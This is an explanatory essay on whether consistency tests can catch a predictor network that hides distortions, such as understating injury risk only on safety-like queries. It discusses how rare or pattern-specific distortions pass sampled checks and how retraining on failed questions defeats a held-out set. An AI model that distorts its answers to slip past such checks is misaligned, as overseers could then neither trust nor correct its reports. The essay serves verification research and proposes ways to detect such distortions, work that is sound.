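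A distortion that depends on how a question looks is easier to catch. Suppose a network understates risk only when a question resembles a guardrail query. For each of ten plants, it gives a probability of 0.01 that the valve change will injure someone, though the posterior probability is 0.20. The tester then asks a question worded like an insurance form: how probable is it that at least one of the ten plants will report an injury from the change? If the injuries are independent and the network answers from the posterior, it gives about 0.89. But the probability that at least one of ten events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, here 0.10, so the residual is 0.79. A network that also understated risk on the insurance form would answer 0.10 or less and pass.

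This suggests choosing held-out questions that are logically tied to the suspected distortion but don't look related to it. Questions whose answers are on record are even better, because a distorted network can then pass only by contradicting the record or giving up part of the distortion.

### What a few hundred questions can miss

If a share v of a query family violates a law, the chance that n random questions from the family all pass is (1 − v)ⁿ. For v = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So if a network passes all 300, the tester can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n when all n questions pass. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by two language models with access to tools, reports that one model made no such claims in 512 trials, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 0.58%.

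This guarantee holds however the developer trained the network, so long as the tester draws the questions at random after training. But it limits only how common violations are, and a serious distortion may be rare. If a distortion affects one query in 100,000, there is a 99.7% chance that 300 random questions will include no affected query. Even if an honest network always passes, a pass then favors honesty by a likelihood ratio of only 1.003. At one error per 100,000 turns, the mental-health chatbot in Bengio and colleagues' example would make its 10,000 coordinated errors over a billion conversation turns. The tester would need about 300,000 random questions for a 95% chance of including an affected query, and would detect the distortion only if such a query left a residual.

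*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) analyses the same problem for long AI-generated documents. In its example, a verifier checks 5 of the 40 claims in a document that contains 2 false ones. The verifier misses both with probability 76%. If half of all documents are reliable and the rest are like this one, a pass raises the chance that a document is reliable from 50% to only 57%. With 2 false claims among 400, the same check would raise it to less than 51%. A predictor that answers an unlimited range of questions is an extreme case of a long document.

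Testers can detect a rare distortion with fewer queries if they guess correctly which kind of query it affects. Suppose a distortion affects one query in 100,000, all of them safety queries, and safety queries make up 1% of all queries. It then affects one safety query in 1,000, so a random sample of about 3,000 safety queries would have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

The threshold for passing a single test also matters. Paleka and colleagues count a check as passed if a bettor's guaranteed profit is below 0.01, which is about the profit available when a forecaster gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Their measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than a simple difference would be, but it can still miss large relative errors. A forecaster that gives a harm a probability of 0.001 and its absence 0.99 passes with a profit of about 0.005, even though the second answer implies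 a probability of 0.01 for the harm, ten times the first. For rare harms, a log residual is safer because a tenfold disagreement always gives 2.3.

### Using the same held-out set again

The 1% limit applies when the developer tests one finished network. A developer whose network fails will usually change it and test again, so each result influences the next version. How much this weakens the evidence depends on what the developer learns from each test.

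Suppose an outside tester keeps the 300 questions secret and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier report was a fail, so the developer learned nothing about which questions the networks got wrong. The 95% limit on the violation rate of the network that passed rises modestly with the number of attempts, from 1% for one attempt to about 2% for 20 and about 3.3% for 1,000. If the tester instead returns the failed questions, the developer can train on them. A network could then pass all 300 while violating the law on every other question in the family.

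Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) that using held-out data to choose a classifier's variables can inflate its score on that data. They created data with random labels, on which no classifier can really do better than 50%, and chose the variables that seemed useful in both the training and held-out data. The resulting classifier scored more than 60% on the held-out data.

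Their remedy is an algorithm that gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. For each quantity the analyst wants to know, the algorithm compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they are far apart, which indicates overfitting, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times. Dwork and colleagues prove that the analyst can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The limit on how often the algorithm can reveal overfitting grows roughly with the square of that size.

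The method assumes that the training data and the held-out data come from the same distribution. A held-out query family differs from the training data on purpose, so the averages on the two would often be far apart and the budget would soon run out. A developer could instead draw two samples from the held-out family, use one freely, and access the other only through the algorithm.

Even then, the algorithm protects only against overfitting to particular questions. Those are easy to replace in coherence tests, which need no correct answers, so a program can generate another 300 at any time. The supply of unfamiliar question families is more limited. Once a developer has chosen training settings because they reduced residuals on insurance-form questions, new questions of that kind still give an accurate estimate of the violation rate in that family but are no longer good evidence about other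 families. If developers recorded every version they tested and what they learned each time, outsiders could judge how unfamiliar a family still is.

### Verifying coherence formally

Sampling misses rare violations, so it would be better to prove that there are none. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (Emerson, 2026) studies how hard this is for two models, one giving the probability of x given y and the other the probability of y given x. The two are compatible if some joint distribution produces both.

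For two yes-or-no statements, the check is whether each multiplies the odds of the other by the same factor. In the grass example, the posterior's odds of wet grass are 0.90/0.10 = 9 if it rains and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 if it does not, so rain multiplies the odds of wet grass by 36. For the answers to be coherent, wet grass must also multiply the odds of rain by 36. If the probability of rain is 0.66 given wet grass, it must be about 0.05 given dry grass. A network that answered 0.30 instead would give a factor of only 4.5, and no joint distribution could fit all four of its conditional answers.

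When x and y have many possible values, the same check applies to every choice of two values of x and two of y. Emerson explains that if all the probabilities are above zero, the models are compatible exactly when every check passes. But if x and y each consist of 20 yes-or-no statements, there are about 3 × 10²³ checks. One failed check proves incompatibility, but Emerson proves that deciding compatibility is co-NP-complete, so a fast method that could rule out a failure in every case is very unlikely to exist. The proof covers models given as arithmetic circuits, which can represent common kinds of neural network. It uses a pair of models that are compatible unless a given logical formula is false for some input, so finding a violation is as hard as finding such an input. If the formula is false for only one input in a billion, a random test will almost always miss the violation.

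Zero probabilities make the problem even harder. Emerson's paper includes an example with three values of x and three of y that passes every four-value check, although no joint distribution has those conditionals. A check around a loop of six values catches the inconsistency, because a ratio that should be 1 is 1/8. With zeros allowed, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder than co-NP. Overconfident networks, such as the largest model Dragonevskiy trained, can therefore be harder to check.

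A developer can't always avoid the search by producing the joint distribution as proof. Emerson shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some compatible pairs of compact models have a joint distribution with no compact description.

*How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026), listed by the website Situational Intelligence in August, examines whether a predictor's answers to many conditional-probability queries can be verified as self-consistent in polynomial time. Its stated motivation is the approach to AI safety that relies on a predictor's honesty. For a network trained to be coherent, it is important to know whether the guarantee of any such method depends on the training.

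Interactive proofs offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the training loss contained. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power asks a more powerful prover a series of questions. Lecture slides from MIT give two central conditions, that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim and that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above some small δ. The second condition, called soundness, covers every possible prover, including one trained to fool the verifier. If δ were 1%, a pass would be at least 100 times more probable for a coherent network with an honest prover than for an incoherent network.

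Such proofs exist for every claim that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all the compatibility problems above. But the prover may need far more computation than any inference network performs. Even a practical version would show only that the network's answers are coherent, not that they are accurate.

### Designs that keep tests informative

Developers who want both consistency training and a useful test can combine the two in several ways. The table compares five designs.

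| Design | What it can show | Main cost | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every law | Whether coherence carries over to new subjects and wordings | No independent law remains for testing | In part: existing experiments trained on selected laws |
| Reserve some families | Whether coherence was fitted only to the trained checks | The network may stay incoherent on the reserved families | Yes, on small models |
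| Have an adversary generate fresh checks | Whether a determined search finds violations that random questions miss | Training the adversary and confirming that its checks are valid | In part: an adversary chose among prepared checks |
| Train twins with and without consistency terms | What the consistency terms changed | About twice the training cost | Yes, on small models |
| Plant known distortions | How often distorted networks pass | Training dozens of extra networks | A simple relative, with deception on request |

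Training on every law makes most sense if coherence is valuable for its own sake. Andrews' betting penalty would cover every law for a batch of answers, but calculating it exactly requires checking every possible combination of true and false statements in the batch. There are 16,384 combinations for 14 unrelated statements and about a billion for 30. Dragonevskiy points out that Andrews' paper contains no training experiments, and Dragonevskiy's own networks were trained on two of the laws.

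Reserving families for testing is hard because many laws imply one another. To keep total probability as an independent test, a developer would have to leave part of what implies it, such as the product rule, out of training on the same questions. But Scientist AI relies on total probability to carry information from recorded facts to unanswered questions, and enforcing it only weakly on safety queries could make the Predictor less accurate where accuracy matters most. A developer could instead reserve less central links, such as the limit on the probability that at least one of ten statements is true, although training on "or" for pairs of statements would partly imply that too. Adding the reserved families to training after a successful test would not solve the problem, because it would produce a different, untested network.

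Paleka and colleagues' ArbitrageForecaster experiment also held out some laws, though it adjusted the model's answers instead of its weights. The adjusted answers did not reliably improve on the held-out laws. This result is informative because answers can satisfy the negation and paraphrase laws without satisfying the product rule or the law of total probability.

An adversary helps with the sampling limit because it searches instead of drawing at random. If violations share a pattern, such as a certain phrase in safety queries, an adversary that learns the pattern can find them even at a rate of one in 100,000. But a search that finds nothing puts no numerical limit on the violation rate, because the adversary may be weak. The adversary can also propose links that do not hold, which would make an honest network appear incoherent. Dragonevskiy's learned bettor still put a quarter of its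 stake on decoys of this kind. The bettor was also built for training, so training would soon remove the violations it found. A developer would need a separate adversary for testing, one whose findings never reached training.

Twin trainings use the same data and settings, but only one twin has the consistency terms in its loss. Dragonevskiy's control groups worked this way and showed that training on facts alone made some violations worse. Twins could also help with hidden distortions, because the twin without consistency terms still has its residuals, and its answers may show a distortion if the data or the rest of the objective produced one. Comparing the twins' answers one question at a time would also show where consistency training had moved them. In the valve example, the probability of a leak would be 0.25 in one twin and 0.07 in the other. A developer couldn't tell from these numbers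 which twin is right, but would know to look for inspection records about leaks. The comparison only works if the twins would otherwise give similar answers, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide a small shift.

Planting distortions is the only one of these designs that measures the missing number, the pass rate of distorted networks. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Train a set of networks in the usual way, and teach half of them a known distortion, such as understating the risks of valve changes.
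2. Continue training all of them with the consistency loss.
3. Test them on the reserved families and record which ones pass.
4. Check whether the distortion is still present in each network that passes, using questions with known answers.

The likelihood ratio is the pass rate of the honest networks divided by that of the networks still distorted. Suppose 19 of 20 honest networks pass, and 14 of 20 planted networks pass even though all 20 are still distorted. The ratio is then 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so the test is weak. To show a ratio of 10, the developer would need about 30 distorted networks that all failed, since zero passes in 30 puts the upper 95% limit on their pass rate at about 9.5%. Dragonevskiy trained ten networks per group with 1.5 billion parameters each, so 30 is realistic at that size, though not for the largest models.

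The last step in the procedure matters because consistency training can repair a planted distortion, leave both the distortion and its residuals in place, or remove only the residuals. Potash's questions could be used for this step. Qiu and colleagues used the same principle to compare honest and deceptive mathematics solutions, but the deception was requested and there was no training against the measure.

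The main doubt about this design is whether planted distortions behave like natural ones. A developer can plant only distortions that somebody has thought of, and 30 networks with the same planted distortion provide evidence about only one kind. A distortion added in a brief round of extra training may also be shallow and tied to a few phrases, which would make it unusually likely to leave residuals on reserved families. The measured likelihood ratio would then be too high. Planting several unrelated distortions, some by altering the original training data, would give a range of ratios. The lowest would be the most cautious choice for a network whose distortions, if any, are unknown.
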